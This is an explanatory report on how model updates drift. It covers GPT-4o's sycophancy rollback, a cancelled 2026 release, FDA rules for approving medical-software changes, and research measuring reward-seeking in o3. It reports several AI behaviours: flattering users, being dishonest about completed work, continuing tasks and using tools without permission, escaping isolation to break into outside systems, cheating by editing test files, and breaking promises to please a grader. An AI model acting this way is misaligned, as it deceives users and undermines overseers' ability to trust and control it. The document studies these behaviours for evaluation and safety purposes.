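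The April update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data, among others. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the model's sycophancy once they were combined. To use feedback, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It didn't explain how fresher data might have contributed.

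### Two changes that pass separately and fail together

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A user describes a bad business idea, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. Training adds up the reward signals and makes the answer with the higher total more likely. The primary signal scores the candid answer 1.0 point higher. Two proposed new signals, A and B, are useful in other ways, but each scores the flattering answer 0.8 points higher.

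| Reward signals in use | Lead of the candid answer |
|---|---|
| Primary only | 1.0 |
| Primary and A | 0.2 |
| Primary and B | 0.2 |
| Primary, A and B | −0.6 |

The threshold here is zero. If only one of the new signals is added, the candid answer still scores higher and training continues to favour it. Adding both gives the flattering answer the higher score, so training starts to favour that instead. The primary signal is as strong as before, but the two new signals together outweigh it.

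A team could predict this result if it had recorded the two falls of 0.8, because 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6, but not if it had recorded only "pass" for A and "pass" for B. The falls add up as they did for the controller, whose margin ran out over three updates, but here they occur in a single release.

But adding up the separate effects is not always enough. Suppose change C lets the model store the fact that a user likes encouragement, and change D rewards answers that the user will like. Each alone might lower the candid answer's lead by only 0.1, since C does not reward using that information and D provides little information about what the user likes. Together they might lower it by 1.2. Statisticians call it an interaction when the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate ones, and even precise tests of each change alone would not reveal it.

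Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical. Ten changes can form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. But only one combination will reach users, so the developer can train that one and test it thoroughly, provided the tests measure the right things.

### Whether the combination was to blame

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the public evidence for it is thin. OpenAI's first statement didn't mention a combination of changes. It said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, also puts much of the blame on the thumbs-up signal. He suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' ratings, and that GPT-4o then learned to get high predicted ratings in ways that had little to do with good answers.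 In his view, reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimizes the easiest one.

Each change "had looked beneficial individually", but that doesn't settle whether the combination caused the sycophancy either. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch evaluations, and it doesn't report having one in the earlier tests of the separate changes. If it had none, the feedback signal alone could have made the model sycophantic without anyone measuring it. To find out, OpenAI could train several versions of the update, each with one change left out, and compare how sycophantic they are. If leaving out any one of several changes removed the sycophancy, the combination caused it. If only the feedback signal mattered, the lesson would mostly be about missing tests rather than combining changes. The account of 2 May reports no such experiment.

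Lambert also says a surprising number of well-respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT more flattering on purpose and reversed the change only because of the backlash, but he considers the change an ordinary error in training and evaluation.

### What the tests of the whole model left out

The second failure is much better established. OpenAI ran several kinds of checks on the combined model, but none of its formal deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy.

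OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good. They run a model on stored sets of questions and cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users, whereas a sycophantic model can harm a user who has no bad intentions. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. It was working on tests of hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but had used these more to track overall progress than to block a release. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance and how models mirror users, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

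In the A/B test, a small number of real users tried the new model and seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests track side-by-side preferences, usage patterns, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are better. A separate check would have needed a measure that users' approval couldn't raise, such as how often the model endorsed a plan that independent judges thought foolish.

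The testers who talked to the model came closest to finding the problem. OpenAI asks experienced staff to try each new model before launch, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". These testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, although it had come up in earlier discussions of GPT-4o. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether those impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good scores. It launched the update, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

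Lambert has some sympathy for the decision to release the update. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals before the release, nearly all of them good, and researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. Models also often feel odd, so a developer that stopped for every vague complaint would seldom release anything. He criticises OpenAI for making its training more complicated faster than it improved its tests. Memory makes testing harder still, because a model with the same weights can behave differently for two people, and testers would have to invent many users with different histories to cover those differences.

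The sycophancy was part of the difference between the two versions, unlike an inherited backdoor, which would be in both. OpenAI had both versions and could have tested them on the same few hundred prompts from users seeking approval for bad ideas. It didn't need to know more about the old model to do this, but it did need to decide to measure sycophancy. The old version was also good enough to go back to, which is a practical benefit of keeping a reference model ready to run.

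### What OpenAI said it would change

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It also said it would formally treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch. This would apply even when A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was an indirect measure or testers' judgement. Spot checks would count for more in the final decision, and some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.

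The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. Afterward, it promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations, and concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The April update supports that conclusion, since each of its parts had seemed minor.

Nearly all of these promises concern the test of the finished model. OpenAI didn't say it would change how it tests each adjustment on its own or how it combines them. This is reasonable if the missing sycophancy test was the main problem, since a good test of the finished model would catch the behaviour whatever its cause. But OpenAI would still have to think of the right test, and it acknowledged that its evaluations won't catch everything.

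### The release that OpenAI called off

In September 2026, OpenAI faced a similar decision and made the opposite choice. It had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, in October. On 28 September, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the company had dropped the release after internal tests. OpenAI confirmed this the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

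Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was worse than its predecessor in two areas. The first was deception, because it wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. The second was "scope authorization", because it would continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. It was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

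This time OpenAI gave more weight to poor alignment results than to better performance, whereas in 2025 it had put good scores and happy users ahead of its testers' unease. It had tightened its rules over the summer, after its models got around the isolation controls during a cybersecurity test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It strengthened its alignment training and thresholds, and for GPT-6 Astra it described a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use".

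OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the process into three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may halt training or withhold the release. Before staff can use a model outside its isolated environment, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Some of these tests look for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions, and others replay records of past Codex work to measure how the model tends to behave. OpenAI runs more alignment and safety tests before a public release. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers and reviews the warnings its monitoring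 raised during staff use to see whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed.

A period of staff use could reveal problems that nobody wrote a test for, but it might still have missed the sycophancy of 2025. Lambert thought it a reasonable criticism that people at the leading laboratories use carefully written prompts or special versions of the models, and so don't see what an average user sees. Few of them are likely to test a model by asking for advice about a failing marriage. The Astra decision also doesn't show that OpenAI has become better at finding behaviour it isn't looking for, because OpenAI was already testing for both faults that stopped the release.

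Jain makes a relative claim (worse than the predecessor in two areas) and an absolute one (not reliable enough to release safely). OpenAI has disclosed the two areas, the direction of the change and the outcome. It does not appear to have published the scores, the pass marks or the size of the decline, and it has not publicly attributed the decline to any particular change in training. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether several changes combined badly, as they may have in GPT-4o, or by what margin the predecessor passed. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

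## Medical software approved one modification at a time

OpenAI decides for itself whether to release a new version of ChatGPT, but a company that sells medical software usually has to ask a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Until 2019, the FDA had approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval, and retraining a model required a separate review. That year the agency proposed to approve a company's update procedure once and then let the company release any update that passed it. The proposal didn't specify what test an update should have to pass.

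*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) compares several possible tests. Feng, Emerson and Simon were mainly worried about bio-creep, a term from drug trials for the gradual decline of a product through a series of approvals that each looked acceptable. Bio-creep is a form of drift. In medical software, any single comparison can also be wrong, because the reviewer has only samples of patients, not proven bounds like those for the controller in the first section.

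A manufacturer can cause bio-creep unintentionally, for example by switching to cheaper measurements or a simpler model. It may also have reasons to change a product that doesn't need changing. Feng and colleagues mention companies that modified products to extend patents, or kept changing them to make it hard for competitors to compare their own products against them.

### Not worse by more than a margin

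A new drug can pass a non-inferiority trial without beating the existing drug, as long as it is no worse by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The test starts from the assumption that the new drug is unacceptably worse, and the drug passes only if the data make that assumption implausible.

The same test works for software. ContaCT, an FDA-authorised program, looks for signs of a blocked large artery in brain scans and alerts a specialist. It flagged 87% of the scans that showed a blockage (its sensitivity) and left alone 89% of those that didn't (its specificity). Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and an update's measured sensitivity is 1 point lower. If the confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to +2 points, the update is non-inferior, because even the worst plausible value is within the margin. With fewer patients, the interval might run from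 −8 to +6, and the update would fail despite the same measured sensitivity.

Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. An update can meet this standard without making the program any better at reading scans. A program that flags scans above some level of suspicion can raise its sensitivity by lowering that level, which also produces more false alarms. If sensitivity rises by 2 points and specificity falls by 3, the update is acceptable with a 5-point margin.

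They used this definition to compare several policies. The simplest approves every update. The latest-version rule tests each update against the most recently approved version, and the first-version rule tests it against the original. The all-versions rule requires an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and limits the total chance of mistaken approvals. A variant of that rule relaxes the limit for manufacturers that make real improvements. For comparison, they included a policy of keeping the original permanently.

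### How acceptable steps add up

Suppose the margin is 0.05 on both measures. Each update lowers one measure by 0.025 and raises the other by 0.0125, alternating which one falls. The figures below start from 0.80 on both measures.

| Update | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8000 | 0.8000 |
| 1 | 0.7750 | 0.8125 |
| 2 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 |
| 3 | 0.7625 | 0.8000 |
| 4 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 |
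| 20 | 0.6750 | 0.6750 |

Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, because one measure falls by only half the margin and the other improves. But each pair of updates lowers both measures by 0.0125, so after 20 updates both are 0.125 lower. Out of every 1,000 patients with the condition, the program then misses 325 instead of 200. Comparing each update with the original would have stopped the decline at the second update, which is worse than the original on both measures.

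Feng and colleagues simulated 200 rounds of this kind. In each round, the manufacturer proposed a model that differed from the currently approved one by these amounts, and the policy approved or rejected it based on data from a limited number of patients. Under the latest-version rule, about nine updates were approved on average. Sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 and specificity from 0.787 to 0.719. Most proposals were rejected, presumably because a gain of 0.0125 is hard to demonstrate statistically, so the uncertainty slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

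### When the first version is a poor reference

In a second simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Feng and colleagues consider this more realistic, since few manufacturers submit only bad updates. For each simulation, the table gives the average number of bad approvals at the worst point, counted over a window of 15 rounds. An approval is bad if the approved model is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version.

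| Policy | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Steady decline: bad approvals | Ups and downs: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | no better than guessing | not given | 0.711 | 15.00 |
| Latest-version rule | 0.715 | 1.18 | 0.801 | 0.02 |
| First-version rule | 0.779 | 0.06 | 0.749 | 6.30 |
| All-versions rule | 0.778 | 0.00 | 0.799 | 0.00 |
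| All-versions rule, relaxed for improvements | 0.777 | 0.00 | 0.799 | 0.00 |
| Keep the original | 0.788 | 0.00 | 0.697 | 0.00 |

The first-version rule worked well against steady decline but badly when performance rose and fell. In the second simulation, the original model had a poor sensitivity of 0.697. Once updates had raised this to about 0.80, a model at 0.72 would have been much worse than the one it replaced but still better than the original. The rule therefore approved about 42 updates, many of which made the model worse.

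The fixed reference model that earlier sections offered as a remedy for drift therefore keeps a product from becoming much worse than it was at the start, but doesn't protect later improvements. The all-versions rule does both. If the measurements were perfect, no approved version could be more than 0.05 below the best earlier one on either measure.

The all-versions rule is slower to approve good updates, and patients seen during the delay get the older, less accurate model. In another simulation, the manufacturer retrained the same kind of model on a growing set of data, so most updates were improvements. Every policy that allowed updates ended with a specificity of about 0.95 or 0.96, but average specificity over all 40 rounds was 0.928 with automatic approval, 0.879 under the latest-version rule and 0.858 under the all-versions rule. The gap was similar when every proposed update was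 4 points better than the current model on both sensitivity and specificity. Average sensitivity was then 0.790 with automatic approval, 0.771 under the latest-version rule and 0.753 under the all-versions rule.

Each simulation had only 50 runs, so even if none of them contained a bad approval, the true share of runs with one could be as high as about 6%.

### Spending and recovering an error budget

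Performance can decline through successive approvals for two separate reasons. One is the losses that the margin tolerates. These add up even if every test gives the right answer, and a perfect measurement would have approved all 20 updates in the first table. The other is mistaken approvals. If a test has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable update, and a manufacturer submits 20 such updates, the chance that at least one gets through is

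1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%,

assuming that the tests are independent. Removing the margin would not prevent this.

The all-versions rule limits tolerated losses through its choice of references, and mistaken approvals through an error budget. In the simulations, the budget was 0.2 for any window of 15 rounds. Each new candidate receives a share of the budget, and that share caps the chance of approving the candidate by mistake. The shares in a window add up to at most 0.2, so the expected number of mistaken approvals in that window is also at most 0.2.

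For example, a manufacturer that uses 0.02 on each candidate can test ten before the budget runs out. Each 0.02 becomes available again when that candidate's test drops out of the window. Using more on one candidate makes a good update easier to approve but leaves less for the next.

Comparing a candidate with many earlier versions doesn't use more of the budget. The rule runs the comparisons in order, from the oldest approved version to the newest, and stops at the first failure. An unacceptable candidate should fail at least one comparison, and to get approved it would have to pass the first of those. The chance of that is at most the candidate's share of the budget.

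The relaxed variant also lets a manufacturer earn budget by producing a new benchmark, which is an approved version that the tests show to be superior to the previous benchmark. The budget is 0.2 with no new benchmark in the window, 0.4 with one and 0.6 with two. Feng and colleagues didn't tie the reward to the number of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate that number. For example, if model A has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.78, and model B has the reverse, each is an acceptable replacement for the other, so a manufacturer could alternate between them forever.

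The guarantee applies to each window, not to the product's whole life. Over 200 rounds, a budget of 0.2 per window allows between two and three bad approvals on average, though the simulated policies made far fewer. A window that never ended would give a lifetime guarantee, but the manufacturer would never get budget back, and the rule would eventually approve almost nothing. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could instead analyse the product thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

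All of this assumes that each test uses new patients. Good medical test data are expensive, so a company may want to reuse a test set. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) warns that the developer learns something about the test set from every result and can end up fitting later updates to it. It proposes limiting what each result reveals. If the developer learns only "pass" or "fail", the possible sequences of updates form a tree. Three rounds have at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible candidates, because the second can depend on one earlier result and the third on two. The reviewer can then limit the chance of a mistaken approval anywhere in the tree.

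### When the patients change

Feng and colleagues assume for most of their study that the patient population stays the same, but their guarantees still hold under some changes. If all the models get better or worse together, for instance because a hospital starts treating sicker patients, their ranking stays the same. In a simulation of such a change, the all-versions rule made hardly any mistakes.

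The rule did badly when the ranking of the models kept changing. In that simulation, every proposed model was worse than the current one on average but better at certain times. The rule approved some of them because of their good periods, and final sensitivity was 0.633, lower than the original model's 0.773.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) allows the population to change at every step, even in response to the software, as when doctors come to trust it too much. The method assumes only a limit on how much worse any model can get from one step to the next. The software can also withhold a prediction, which incurs a fixed penalty because a doctor then has to manage without it.

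The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving everything to always declining, and gives more weight to those that have done well. After each period, it multiplies a strategy's weight by

exp(−λ × loss),

where the loss measures how bad the strategy's predictions were and λ (lambda) sets how quickly the weights shift. With λ = 1.6, about the value in Feng's simulations, a strategy that loses 0.1 per period gains on one that loses 0.3. If they start with equal weights, the better one has about 25 times the weight of the other after ten periods.

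Feng proves that the average loss over time can't exceed the penalty for declining by more than a chosen margin. Because this penalty is fixed, the reference can't drift, as it could when earlier policies compared the software with a previous version. But the margin may be large. In the simulations it was 60% of the penalty. The guarantee also covers only the average, so the loss in some periods can be much higher.

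The best single strategy differed among Feng's four simulations, but the version of the method with the widest range of strategies did at least as well as the best one in each. Feng also used records from intensive care units at a Boston hospital to test the method on predicting which patients would die there. A model trained at the start and never updated got worse over ten years, with its loss rising from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every retrained model kept the average loss at 0.075, and the new method kept it at about 0.08. The hospital's data changed slowly, so the test provides little evidence about sudden changes. It does show that refusing all updates is also risky, because a model can get worse even if its weights don't change.

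Both studies depend on learning fairly soon whether each prediction was right, which is easy for some products and very hard for others. When the company GRAIL evaluated a blood test for early signs of cancer, it judged each result by whether a doctor diagnosed cancer within 30 months. A manufacturer that updated such a test every month would release 30 versions before it had full results for the first. The test result can also affect which patients doctors examine closely, and therefore which cancers they find.

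### Comparison with a device already on the market

American law has long let manufacturers get a medical device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. This procedure is known as 510(k). The two devices must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Riskier devices generally need full premarket approval, and a new kind of device with no predicate can use a route called De Novo.

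A device cleared by comparison can become the predicate for another. If device B is equivalent to A, and C is equivalent to B, C can reach the market without anyone comparing it with A. When each applicant chooses the newest device as its predicate, the chain has the same form as the latest-version rule. The simulated losses don't apply here, because substantial equivalence is a judgement about the whole device and has no single numerical margin, but this form of comparison doesn't prevent small losses from adding up. A fault that nobody has noticed in the predicate also doesn't count as a difference if the new device shares it, as with a backdoor in a base model.

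Mistaken approvals can build up too. Feng and colleagues observe that the FDA in effect gives manufacturers a new allowance for error with every clinical trial.

### Plans that approve changes in advance

Congress wrote the FDA's 2019 proposal into law in December 2022, allowing manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications to a device and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Three FDA officials stress in a webinar that such plans are optional (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025), in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*).

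The FDA published guidance on change control plans for AI devices on 4 December 2024 and reissued it on 18 August 2025, according to Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*. The August version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), is final and covers all three routes to market. Its recommendations are not binding. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, point out that the guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new submission.

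The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024) recommends that the company test each modified device against both the original version and the last modified one. Before any changes begin, the company should also assess each planned modification separately against the unmodified device, explain how the modifications affect one another, and describe their cumulative impact. In its account of its April 2025 update, OpenAI raised much the same concern about changes that had looked fine separately.

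One example in the guidance is a program that warns intensive care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The plan requires false alarms to fall significantly and sensitivity to stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. If the retrained program can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise this without a new submission, because the plan didn't cover it.

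Comparing a new version with both the original and the version just before it is better than comparing it with either alone, but weaker than comparing it with every earlier version. Suppose the margin is 0.05 and five successive versions have sensitivities of 0.80, 0.90, 0.86, 0.82 and 0.78. Each of the last three is 0.04 below the one before it, and none is more than 0.02 below the original, so they all pass both comparisons, although the fifth version is 0.12 below the second. Comparing with every earlier version would have led to the fourth being rejected, because it is 0.08 below the second. A company could add this comparison to its plan, and the FDA could ask for it when it reviews the acceptance criteria.

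The FDA also asks how a company will keep developers from learning too much about test data they reuse. Its list of questions about statistical analysis covers sample size, missing data and high-risk groups of patients, but not the total chance of a mistaken approval over a series of updates. A plan could therefore test every update at the 5% level without limiting that total. The risk is smaller if the plan includes few modifications, and the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific ones.

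In the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, Congress also limited 510(k) predicates to the version of a device that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under its plan. A company can't update its device ten times under a plan and then use the tenth version, which the FDA has never reviewed, to get another device cleared. The FDA can clear a plan for a 510(k) device only if the device would remain substantially equivalent to its own predicate after the changes.

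The restriction ends if the manufacturer later submits the modified device for some other reason and the FDA clears it. That version can then become a predicate. The agency wants a summary of the changes already made and of the device's current performance, but it doesn't intend to review again whether changes that followed the plan were adequate. Changes supported by the company's own tests can therefore become part of the reference for future devices, which makes the plan's choice of comparison and margin especially important.

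When a company retrains a model on new data, China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, uses the last registered version as the reference. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, the company must submit the update for review if its performance differs from that version's by a statistically significant amount. Otherwise, the company can handle the update itself. Only a new registration changes the reference, so small changes can't shift it. But a rule based on significance reverses the burden of proof used in a non-inferiority test. If sensitivity falls from 87% to 80%, and each figure comes from a separate group of 100 patients with the condition, the difference isn't statistically significant, so the update would count as minor. With the same data, the update would fail a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin.

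## Models that behave the same in tests for different reasons

A regulator who compares two versions of a medical program looks at measured performance, such as the share of blocked arteries each one flags, but two versions can get the same results for different reasons. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of detecting signs of the disease. This works while some hospitals have far more pneumonia patients than others, but it can fail on X-rays from a new hospital. A test on X-rays from the original hospitals would not reveal the problem.

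Language models can also learn the wrong thing and still score well. In training and testing, a grader (usually an automated process) scores the model's answers. A model may learn to do what users ask, or it may learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly. These two usually don't conflict. A model's "motive" here means whichever one its behaviour follows when they do, and the word needn't imply that the model has feelings.

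| Situation | Motive: help the user | Motive: please the grader |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants a sorting function, and the grader tests it thoroughly | Writes a correct function | Writes a correct function |
| The user asks a factual question, and the grader has the right answer | Gives the right answer | Gives the right answer |
| The user wants a summary, and the grader checks it against the source | Summarises accurately | Summarises accurately |
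| The user wants two features, and the grader tests only one | Builds both | May build only the tested one |

If a test contains only situations like the first three, both models give the same answers, so neither comparing their scores nor reading the answers side by side would distinguish them. An update could therefore replace one motive with the other, and a difference check based on that test would find no change.

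Adding more test questions helps if the two motives lead to different answers on some of them. If the answers differ on 1% of the inputs a reviewer samples from, 300 random questions have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those inputs. But if the answers differ only when nobody is grading, no number of graded questions will reveal the difference.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

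To tell the motives apart, a researcher has to make them conflict. The simplest way is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes one such test. A user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

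The model may recognise the conflict as a test, which weakens this approach. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in one example and wrote its code in the style users preferred. A model that acts only to satisfy its grader could also write in that style, because it may predict that this particular test rewards siding with the user.

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, therefore put the information into the model's weights instead, by fine-tuning it on invented articles, memos and training manuals that treated a false claim as common knowledge. They used about 4,600 documents for each set of claims. The documents described what the grader or the users preferred, but never how AI models behave, so the model couldn't simply imitate behaviour it had read about.

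They made two copies of each version. One copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. The grader gap is

(rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions when users prefer them).

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both would have a gap near zero.

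The documents have to describe both parties, because a model can infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial, the team took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it only that EU law preferred comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law and started using comprehensions, so the team couldn't tell which party it was trying to please.

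The main experiment used four versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. It tested every pairing of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law) on three choices of coding style. Each combination had two fine-tuned copies, making 36 models per version and 144 in all.

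On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader, whichever party opposed it. In pairings without the grader, the gap between the two parties stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python exercises and on a task about keeping a promise. It was smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that came with a moral dilemma.

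### More honest or less honest, depending on the belief

Using the wrong kind of loop in a program is harmless, so the team repeated the experiment with honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its work. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

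| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |

Further training more than doubled the rate of broken promises under the second belief, but a reviewer who compared the two versions only under the first belief would conclude that it had made the model more honest. The gap between the two beliefs rose from 16 points to 78. The team found a similar pattern in a test that pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

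These percentages don't measure how often o3 normally breaks promises. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate well below its original level, probably because they contained so much about honesty. The late version stayed near its original rate with the documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

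### How far the experiment identifies a motive

Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models they had trained to have particular motives. Starting from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, they made one version that tried to please users, one that tried to please the grader and one that tried to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. On the other three sets of tasks, its results for the user-pleasing model pointed slightly towards the grader instead.

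They blame that model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the preference for users was the one learned least well. The trained model's gap still moved towards users compared with the original's. The relative claim, that training made the model more responsive to users, was therefore correct, but the method didn't support the absolute claim that the model followed users first.

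A harder check used two models that the team hadn't trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded them for passing programming tests, and they had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The average grader gap on list comprehensions was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it was 15 points compared with 2. This matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had taken to cheating more strongly. The invented documents didn't mention editing test files, so the larger gaps in the cheating versions suggest a general tendency to please the grader, not just a habit of editing test files.

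The team tested several alternative explanations for the trend in o3 and found none that accounted for it. Later versions might, for example, absorb documents better, or reason for longer and so be more likely to recall them. If that were the whole explanation, the gaps between users, leadership and EU law should also have grown, but they hardly did.

The documents about the grader may also have been more convincing than the others. The team argues that this could bias the size of a gap but not its growth, since every version read the same documents. That seems slightly too strong, because the gap would also grow if later versions responded more to whatever made those documents convincing.

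A more basic limit is that the team measured fine-tuned copies but drew conclusions about the original models. This assumes that fine-tuning changed the intended beliefs and nothing else that matters. That assumption needs checking because the effects of a narrow fine-tune can spread far beyond its target. The team acknowledges that it didn't run a general difference check, comparing the copies with the originals on a broad set of unrelated prompts.

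A small gap is also hard to interpret. The grader's preferences may not influence the model, or the model may have failed to recall the documents during the task, which happened often in some settings. The team had to adjust its procedure many times before it worked reliably, so a reviewer who tried it on a new model and found no gap couldn't be sure why.

The trend comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. It doesn't show how the released o3 would behave, because that model also had safety training. The experiment also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. Approval might be the model's final goal, or a means to another goal, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Either goal would produce the same behaviour in this experiment, but they might lead to different behaviour once the grader no longer had any influence.

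### Why training might favour pleasing the grader

A behaviour can spread in training without being rewarded itself, as long as it tends to occur in answers that score well. Suppose 20% of a model's answers include some reasoning about what the grader will check. Of those answers, 80% pass, compared with 60% of the rest. If training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its success, the new share is

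(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 25%.

The grader did not evaluate the reasoning, yet the reasoning's share rose from 20% to 25%. The Price equation from evolutionary biology gives the same result. In this simple case, the change in a trait's share equals the covariance between the trait and the reward, divided by the average reward. Here that is 0.032/0.64 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

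*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on small language models. The experiment added an artificial trait to some answers. The trait was correlated with the quality of the answers but wasn't part of the reward. The equation tracked the trait's spread very closely. A trait that appeared in none of the answers couldn't spread, however strongly it was linked to reward.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea to the training of a larger system. How often a behaviour occurred before reinforcement learning gave some indication of how often it would occur afterwards, but the rate could change dramatically. The prediction improved when it also took into account how much the reward favoured the behaviour:

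change per batch of training = κη × π × Ā.

Here π is how often the behaviour occurs, Ā is its average advantage in reward, and κη is a constant for the training method. Training reinforces a behaviour that appears in 1% of answers with an advantage of 0.5 as strongly as one that appears in 10% of answers with an advantage of 0.05. A related equation for the reward itself, with the constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains across 318 training runs with a correlation of 0.79.

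A developer could use these measurements before an update to estimate which behaviours the update will make more common. The developer would need to list those behaviours in advance and have some way to recognise them, so the method doesn't help with a motive nobody has thought of. Recognition can also be difficult. For example, reasoning about a grader is easy to count when the model writes it down, but much harder when it doesn't.

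Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a general framework for measuring the pressures that make traits spread. One such pressure may be the variety of training tasks. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

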